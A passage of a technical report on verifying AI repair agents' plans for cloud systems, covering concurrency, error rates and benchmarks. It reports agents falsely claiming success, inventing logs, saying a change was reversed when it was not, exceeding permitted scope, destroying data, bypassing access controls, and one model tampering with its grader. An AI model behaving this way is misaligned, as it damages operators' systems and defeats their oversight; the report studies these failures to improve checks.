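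### Plans that run at the same time

The Enactors' failure required an unlucky order of events, and the number of possible orders grows quickly as plans are added. The steps of two five-step plans can interleave in 10!/(5! × 5!) = 252 ways, one for each choice of which five of the ten positions belong to the first plan. With three such plans, there are 15!/(5! × 5! × 5!) = 756,756 ways. A checker that tests each plan alone covers none of the orders in which steps from different plans mix.

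Even two-step plans can conflict. Suppose one agent is raising a database's connection limit by 200 and another is raising it by 50. Each reads the current limit of 200 and then writes a new one. The correct result is 450, but if both read before either writes, the limit ends up at 400 or 250, depending on which agent writes last. This happens in four of the six possible orders of the reads and writes.

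Most ways of interleaving the steps of larger plans are equivalent, because the order of two unrelated steps makes no difference. If only one step in each of two five-step plans touches something shared, a checker needs to consider two cases instead of 252. But it is hard to know what is shared. *How Bad Can a Bug Get?* (2019) describes an experiment that injected bugs into the cloud software OpenStack, where 37.5% of the resulting failures spread from the part of the system with the bug to another part. Working repairs should spread less trouble than bugs do, but the figure shows why two plans with separate targets can still affect each other.

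### Automation that undoes or worsens a repair

Many systems run programs that continually compare the real settings with the desired ones and correct any difference, so a repair that changes only the real settings may not last. *Automated Cloud Remediation* (Perez, 2024) describes a client whose CloudFormation template, AWS's equivalent of a Terraform file, included a firewall rule that admitted all IPv4 traffic. A security tool removed the rule from the live system, and CloudFormation restored it to match the template. The two tools kept removing and restoring the rule for a whole weekend before anyone noticed. Perez works for a company that sells remediation services and doesn't name the client, but the mechanism is easy to understand.

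The security tool's plan would have passed a check, because the rule existed, the tool had permission to remove it, and the rule was gone afterwards. But the postcondition held only briefly. A lasting repair would have changed the template. Step B has the same weakness if the shop's Terraform files still set the connection limit to 200, because the next Terraform run could reverse the repair and restart the database again. A check must therefore cover which program controls each setting, as well as the setting's current value. This kind of silent overwriting is common. Tang and colleagues attribute 60% of one group of configuration failures between open-source systems to it.

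Automatic recovery can also make a failure worse. On 29 September 2026, a planned deployment in Sweden cleared the stored data that one of Azure's AI services relied on. Requests to a service behind it rose to about 20 times their normal level and used up its network connections. That service's health check required a database connection, so copies of the service that couldn't connect restarted, leaving fewer to handle the load. According to Azure, the database was healthy. Engineers added capacity, but this didn't help. The service began to recover only when they changed the health check, more than five and a half hours after customers were first affected.

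A plan to add capacity would have looked reasonable to any reviewer, because the service was overloaded. To predict that the plan would fail, the reviewer would have had to know about the health check. This kind of information is harder to get when several companies run the systems. *Icebergs in the Clouds* (2012) warned that control programs that each work well alone could become unstable together, and that cloud providers have a commercial reason not to share the details needed to analyse this.

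### No transaction covers every system

The shop's plan involves Kubernetes, a database, a firewall and a queue, and no single transaction can make the changes to all four succeed or fail together. If the agent's connection drops halfway through, some changes will be in place and others won't.

The DynamoDB failure shows that small transactions don't solve this. Each Enactor used a transaction to update an address, so every address received a complete plan. But no transaction covered the whole list, so one address could receive an old plan while the rest had a newer one. The transactions also didn't prevent the check at the start from going out of date.

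If the agent requests a database restart and gets no reply, the restart may have failed, or it may have succeeded and the reply was lost. After each unanswered request, the agent starts its next step with one more unknown about the state of the systems.

A checker therefore has to determine whether the system would be acceptable if the plan stopped after any of its steps. If the safer version of the shop's plan stops after the database restart, checkout may appear to work while paid orders sit in a holding queue that nothing reads. Bilal and colleagues make a related point about networks, where finding the right new configuration is only part of the problem because putting it in place can cause disruption.

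### Partial remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to repeat each check just before the step that depends on it. Suppose a plan depends on 20 systems, and each changes at random about once every two days, for a total of about ten changes a day. If half an hour passes between the check and the action, the chance that something changes in that time is 1 − e^(−10/48), or about 19%. If five seconds pass, it is about 0.06%. Systems change more often during an incident, and some checks take longer than five seconds, so the real improvement would be smaller.

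Some systems can eliminate the gap between the check and the action by combining them. The agent might tell a database to "set the limit to 400 only if the settings are still at version 17", and the database would test the condition and make the change as one operation. A similar condition on each DNS update, allowing a plan to replace only an older one, would have stopped the old plan at AWS. AWS turned off the automation worldwide until it could fix the fault and add protection against incorrect plans. But a conditional change usually covers facts in only one system. Kubernetes can make a rollback depend on checkout's current version, but it can't prevent the database's table layout from changing during the rollback.

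A lock can cover several systems, preventing anyone else from changing them until the plan finishes. STRATUS's safety proof assumes a rule of this kind. Locking causes delay, which matters during an outage, and it works only if every person and program obeys the lock, which a CloudFormation template or an automatic restart may not do. Locks also have to expire in case their holder crashes. A holder that is only slow may then continue after its lock has expired, much as the first Enactor continued after its check was out of date. Numbering the locks prevents this if each target system rejects instructions that carry an old number, but many systems can't do that.

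Splitting the plan reduces uncertainty, because the agent can carry out one step, observe the result and check the next step against it. If the plan starts with 20 unknown yes-or-no facts and the first step settles ten of them, the number of possible states falls from 1,048,576 to 1,024. Working in steps takes time, however, and leaves the system half-changed between them. For example, after the October outages, Microsoft added stages and longer waits to Azure Front Door's rollouts, and made servers finish processing a new configuration before reporting success. Tiwari and colleagues report that a change that used to reach the whole network in 5 to 10 minutes then took about 45. They expected to recover most of that time once each server could test a configuration in isolation, and Microsoft has since finished that work.

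Extra stages also give no protection when people bypass them. On 9 October 2025, three weeks before the larger Front Door outage, the protection system correctly blocked some faulty data. Engineers then cleaned up the blocked records by hand, bypassing the protection and letting the data through. Tiwari and colleagues put the loss of availability at about 6% in Europe and 16% in Africa. Microsoft now requires repairs like this clean-up to pass the same checks as any other change.

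Interface contracts address the fault in step A most directly, and some are simple to enforce. CrowdStrike now compares the number of inputs on each side of the interface whenever it builds its software. Tests across an interface can reveal less obvious assumptions. Tang and colleagues built a tool that tests Spark together with the data warehouse Hive. It found 15 new discrepancies, nine of which the developers had acknowledged by the time the paper appeared.

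Verifying a plan that spans many systems takes a lot of work because there are so many interfaces to check. Twenty systems have 190 possible pairs, and if each system has two versions in use, there are 760 combinations to test. Most pairs never interact, which reduces the work, but someone has to find out which ones do. Contracts also go out of date as software changes, so Krentsel and colleagues recommend versioning important assumptions as well as monitoring them. For the shop, every checkout release could list the table layouts it supports. Kubernetes could then block release 41 from starting unless the live database uses one of those layouts.

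The last remedy is to choose a repair that stays within systems the team can model well. Release 42 uses up the available connections in about 25 minutes, so the shop could restart its checkout servers in rotation every 20 minutes. That plan doesn't change the tables, the firewall or the order queue, or restart the database. It still depends on one assumption about another system, that the database frees a server's connections when the server restarts, but the shop can test this on one server in a minute. The repair is clumsy, and the developers would still have to fix release 42 in the morning.

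## Measuring how well the checks work

The shop could run every check described so far and still not know how many harmful plans get through. To find out, it has to test the checker on plans already shown by other means to be sound or harmful.

### Error rates and base rates

Four figures describe a checker in use. The miss rate is the share of harmful plans that it accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of sound plans that it stops. The other two are the share of plans it sends to a person and the delay it adds to each repair. A team needs all four because a checker can lower its miss rate by stopping more sound plans, sending more plans to people, or taking longer. GuardedAct, for example, had a low rate of harm but sent 35% of its actions to people.

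Suppose the shop's agent writes 1,000 plans, of which 200 would do harm. The checker stops 90% of the harmful plans (180) and wrongly stops 10% of the sound ones (80). It accepts the other 740, including 20 harmful ones. An evaluator could report these 20 false acceptances as 10% of the harmful plans or as 2.7% of the accepted plans. The 10% describes the checker, while the 2.7% also depends on the base rate, which is how often the agent writes a harmful plan.

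Now suppose a better agent writes only 20 harmful plans in 1,000, and the checker stays the same.

| | 20% of plans harmful | 2% of plans harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful plans stopped | 180 of 200 | 18 of 20 |
| Sound plans stopped | 80 of 800 | 98 of 980 |
| Harmful plans among those accepted | 20 of 740 (2.7%) | 2 of 884 (0.2%) |
| Harmful plans among those stopped | 180 of 260 (69%) | 18 of 116 (16%) |

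The accepted plans are now much safer, but most of the stopped plans are sound, so an engineer who reviews them may stop reading carefully, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did. The checker's error rates haven't changed, so comparing two checkers by the share of accepted plans that are harmful is fair only if both were tested on the same plans.

False rejections also prolong outages. Suppose a person takes 15 minutes to review each stopped plan and always decides correctly. At the lower base rate, 98 sound repairs wait about 24 hours in total so that the checker can stop 18 harmful ones. The delay is worthwhile if the average harmful plan would do more damage than about 82 minutes of outage. Step B's 40-second interruption of the warehouse does far less damage than that, and step D's loss of paid orders probably does far more. The shop should therefore count misses separately for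 each kind of harm, because a checker that caught every bad restart but missed every bad deletion could still have a low overall miss rate.

### How much a clean record proves

A checker that has never let a harmful plan through may only have been lucky. If a fraction *p* of the accepted plans is harmful, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a given *p* with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%:

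(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so the condition becomes *p* ≥ 3/*n*. After 100 clean runs, the true rate could still be 3%. Showing that it is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs if all of them are clean, or about 4,700 if one does harm.

This calculation gives an upper limit on the share of accepted plans that are harmful. The miss rate depends only on harmful plans. A checker that catches 30 out of 30 has a miss rate below about 10%, and it would have to catch 300 out of 300 to show a rate below 1%. If 2% of the agent's plans are harmful, the shop would need 15,000 plans to see 300 harmful ones. The 17% miss rate of Anthropic's automated reviewer came from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

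Repeated runs on the same incident add less information than the same number of runs on different incidents. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) ran repair agents 3,000 times, but on only 20 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of its 300 runs. If those runs had been independent, the margin of error would have been about plus or minus six percentage points. Fu and colleagues accounted for the repetition by resampling the tasks, which gave a range of 43% to 74%. About 38 independent runs would have given the same precision.

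### Checks that share a blind spot

How much a second check lowers the miss rate depends on how often both checks miss the same plans. If each check misses 10% of harmful plans and their mistakes are independent, only 1% get past both. In the example with 200 harmful plans, that means 2 get through instead of 20. If both checks miss the same plans, all 20 still get through.

Most pairs fall somewhere in between. Suppose the shop's simulator and its language-model judge both use the inventory that lists the old table layout. The inventory hides the fault in 5% of harmful plans, including step A, so both checks always miss those. Each check also misses one in 19 of the remaining harmful plans at random, which brings its own miss rate to 10%. The chance that both miss a harmful plan is then

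0.05 + 0.95 × (1/19)² ≈ 0.053

A third check that uses the same inventory would reduce this only to 5.0%, and adding more such checks could not take it below 5%. The two language-model judges that Yang tested overlapped about this much. For step A, a test order on a copy of today's database would help more than another judge, because its result doesn't depend on the inventory.

However, independent checks can stop more sound plans. If the shop stops every plan that either check rejects, and each check wrongly rejects 10% of sound plans, two checks that make independent mistakes would stop 19% of sound plans, while two that make identical mistakes would stop only 10%.

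A team can measure how often two checks miss the same plans by running both on the same set of harmful plans and counting how many both accept. Multiplying miss rates from separate tests doesn't measure this, because it assumes the checks fail independently.

### What current benchmarks measure

Benchmarks for repair agents inject faults into a running system, let an agent attempt a repair, and use a program to check whether it worked. This program is also a checker, and an agent's score depends heavily on what the program tests. Fu and colleagues compared the tests in several benchmarks, and *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) added a benchmark with many overlapping faults.

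| Benchmark | Size | When a repair counts as successful | Collateral damage | Best repair result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITBench | 42 operations scenarios | The alert clears | Not tested | 50% of 18 problems (STRATUS with GPT-4o) |
| SREGym | 90 problems | The fault is gone and the system is healthy | Not tested | 78.5% (STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| Incident-Arena | 20 tasks | The service recovers, and the repair lasts and stays within its permitted scope | Fails the repair | 59% (GPT-6 Astra, average over reasoning settings) |
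| SRE-Marathon | About 60 faults per run | The fault's symptoms disappear and stay away | Measured separately | 2.4% of faults (a fixed runbook) |

ITBench's rule is the weakest. Step D would clear the shop's queue alert by deleting paid orders, and a benchmark that checked only the alert would count this as a success. The ITBench result in the table comes from an old model. ITBench-AA, a newer version with 59 tasks, tests only diagnosis from recorded data. Fu and colleagues cite a report that frontier models scored below 50% on it. Clark and colleagues, who built SREGym, point out that recorded data can't be used to test repairs because it gives an agent no live system to change. On SREGym, the best agents diagnosed up to 72.6% of the problems.

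Incident-Arena gives the clearest measure of what a weaker test would miss. Its tasks use business-management software, an online shop, and a chat system that the researchers built, all running on Kubernetes. After the agent finishes, customer traffic continues for three minutes while one gate tests whether the service has recovered. A second gate restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair holds. It also fails any agent that exceeded its permitted scope or damaged protected data.

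Across ten models, the service recovered in 2,129 of 3,000 attempts (71%), but 990 of those recoveries failed the second gate, so only 38% of attempts passed both. GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 54%. Grok 4.7 and Muse Spark 1.3 each had a pass rate of 26%. The paper's figures for Astra's best single setting range from 60% to 65%.

Some of the 990 repairs did no harm but didn't survive a restart. In 448 failures, the agent had changed a setting that the task didn't permit it to change, most often in a different part of the system from the fault. The benchmark defined what each task permitted, so a real operator might have accepted some of these changes. The paper's totals are also inconsistent (1,948 failures in the text, but 1,861 according to the two gates), so the exact shares are uncertain.

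In 1,638 attempts, the agent carried out every action in the reference solution, yet only 59% of those attempts passed. Some agents declared success before the service had recovered, often when the fault had left a backlog or duplicate records behind. Others kept making changes after the fix, including 38 attempts in which the agent repaired a connection pool and then raised its size past the permitted maximum. A checker that compared the agents' plans with a list of the correct actions would have found nothing missing from any of these attempts.

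Fu and colleagues cite similar gaps in other work. On DBA-Bench, a set of 106 database problems that also tests whether repairs cause collateral damage, human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the problems and the best automated method repaired 17.9%. In another study, between 39.5% and 62% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid repair.

SRE-Marathon puts an agent in charge of a demonstration application for about 90 minutes. Faults come and go, with about six active at a time, and the agent can act every two minutes. Tian and colleagues tested a fixed runbook and nine agents, each with two inexpensive models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. For each fault, an agent earns a third of a point for grouping the alerts correctly, a third for finding the right cause, and a third for a repair. The best agent scored 41.3 out of 100, almost entirely for grouping alerts and finding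 causes.

The repair rate is low partly because each fault disappears on its own after 4 to 12 minutes, which puts agents under time pressure. In shorter runs with five faults that lasted until the end, one agent repaired half of them, compared with 0.6% in the long runs. Other conditions also changed, so time pressure alone doesn't explain the difference.

Agents often acted on the right service without repairing it. The same agent took 46 actions in the long runs with Kimi K2.5, and 44 targeted a service with an active fault that the agent never repaired. A check that only tested whether the target was failing would have passed all 44.

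Tian and colleagues also compare the number of failed and slow requests with the number in a run where nobody acts. One agent ended with 50% more than this baseline, although only 1.5% of its actions fell outside the affected services. This suggests that a repair can stay within its scope and still make matters worse. However, the comparison is noisy. An agent that never acted had 7% fewer failed and slow requests than the baseline, and another had 24% more after only five actions in three runs.

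### Evidence from the field

Researchers choose the faults in a benchmark, so real failures may look different. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) searched 16,586 public GitHub issue reports about coding models and agents and confirmed 547 failures that harmed or endangered a user's work. It rated 326 of these high or critical in severity. The agent broke an explicit instruction or constraint in 40% of the incidents, destroyed data or code in 24%, and bypassed an access control in 18%, and one incident could fall into several categories. More than 65% happened during bug fixing or setup and configuration, the kinds of coding work closest to repairing a live system.

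These percentages can't show how often agents fail. People are more likely to report a severe failure than a mild one, and nobody files an issue about a session that went well. If two-thirds of all agent sessions involved bug fixing or setup, those tasks would produce two-thirds of the failures without being any riskier than others. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that they can't estimate failure rates for each task. Elsewhere they write that access to change a codebase makes a breakdown more likely, but their data can't establish this. Public reports also leave out most incidents inside companies. Many of the reports concern Claude Code, which Al Hasan and Biswas attribute to the tool's popularity. Most of the reports date from 2025, so they involve older models.

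The collection is more useful as a source of faults to test for. In 86 incidents, the agent claimed to have done something without evidence that it had, and in 53 it produced false evidence, such as invented logs. In one case, a developer told the agent to add code without changing existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, then said it had reversed the change when it hadn't. A checker could be misled in the same way if it took an agent's word that a backup of the order queue existed.

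There is less evidence from real operations for AI agents that can change systems than for those that can only read data. Bilal and colleagues examined 13 AI systems. Eight could only read data, and researchers had evaluated six of those in production or on production incidents. Five could propose or make changes, and researchers had evaluated only one of those on a real operational case. The other four had only controlled tests. Thirteen systems are too few for precise percentages, but the pattern is worrying because an agent's mistakes do more damage when it can change systems.

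*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (Balasubramanian, 2026) gives a more encouraging figure. Among studies of operations agents whose setting was clear, 39% used production data or a production deployment. The two reviews are compatible, since the reports on three of the four deployed systems that Balasubramanian describes mainly cover diagnosis or triage. The fourth system, DualLane, had a reported accuracy of 96.5% in offline tests and 7.1% "agent-induced errors" after more than a year in use. Balasubramanian, who worked mainly from abstracts, doesn't define these errors, so it isn't clear whether the offline tests predicted them. Every report from production came from the organisation that built the agent, and none had been independently replicated.

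### How to test a checker

The shop can't infer from these results how its own checker would perform on its own systems. To test this most directly, it could take 300 plans from past repairs that worked, copy each one, and add a single known fault to the copy. It would then count false rejections among the originals and misses among the copies. Since each copy differs from its original in only one place, a checker couldn't score well just by rejecting plans that look unusual.

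The 300 faults might include 60 of each of five kinds: an outdated fact, a forgotten dependency, an address range that is too wide, the deletion of the only copy of some data, and a false claim that an earlier step succeeded. If the checker catches all 60 of one kind, its miss rate for similar faults is below about 5%.

Someone also has to check the labels by running both versions of each plan in a test environment. The original should work, and the copy should do the intended harm. Fu and colleagues did something similar for every Incident-Arena task, confirming that a scripted repair passed and that doing nothing failed. They also tested whether their checks would catch a false report. In a modified task, a hidden process restored the fault about once a second, so no repair could last. The agent reported success in 11 of 17 runs, and the checks caught all 11. This is a good test, but with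 only 11 false reports, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 24%.

The people who write the checker's rules shouldn't see the planted faults, or they may write rules that catch those faults and little else. Yang's rules missed more than half of the harmful actions in a collection they hadn't been written for. The scoring also needs a separate standard. IaC-Guard-V lacked one because it used the same scanner to guide the repairs and grade them. The agent must also have no access to the checker. In an earlier version of Incident-Arena, Claude Opus 5 ran its own code on the part of the system that graded its work.

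Planted faults cover only the mistakes that people have thought of, so the shop should also run the checker in shadow mode. The checker's verdict on every real plan is recorded, but it blocks nothing, and the approver doesn't see it before deciding. A few months of this would give realistic figures for the delay and for the share of plans that the checker would stop. It would reveal much less about how often the checker misses harmful plans, because if the agent writes 50 plans a week and 2% are harmful, a year would produce only about 52 harmful plans.

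Agreement with the approvers is a poor measure of the checker's quality. If approvers accept 95% of plans, a checker that accepts everything will agree with them 95% of the time. *SOCpilot* had a related weakness, because it used analysts' past actions as the standard for what was useful. The shop should instead judge each verdict by what happened after the plan ran. Plans the approvers rejected never ran, so the shop would have to rehearse them in a test environment.

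The team should then review every false acceptance to find out whether the checker's code, the requirements or the environment model caused it, and correct the cause. They can also add new variations of the missed fault to the set of planted faults.

Some false acceptances will never set off an alarm. Step C could leave the database open to the internet for months without slowing any orders. The shop should therefore have an engineer closely examine a random sample of accepted plans, including those that seemed to go well. A language model could help, but its judgement needs testing too. When four models checked the same 2,272 Incident-Arena attempts for signs of cheating, one flagged 15% of them and another flagged 68%.

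The results apply only to the combination of agent, checker and systems that the shop tested. After a change to one rule, rerunning the planted faults may be enough. A new planning model can make mistakes that nobody has planted yet, so the shop should return to shadow mode before letting the checker approve that model's plans without human review.
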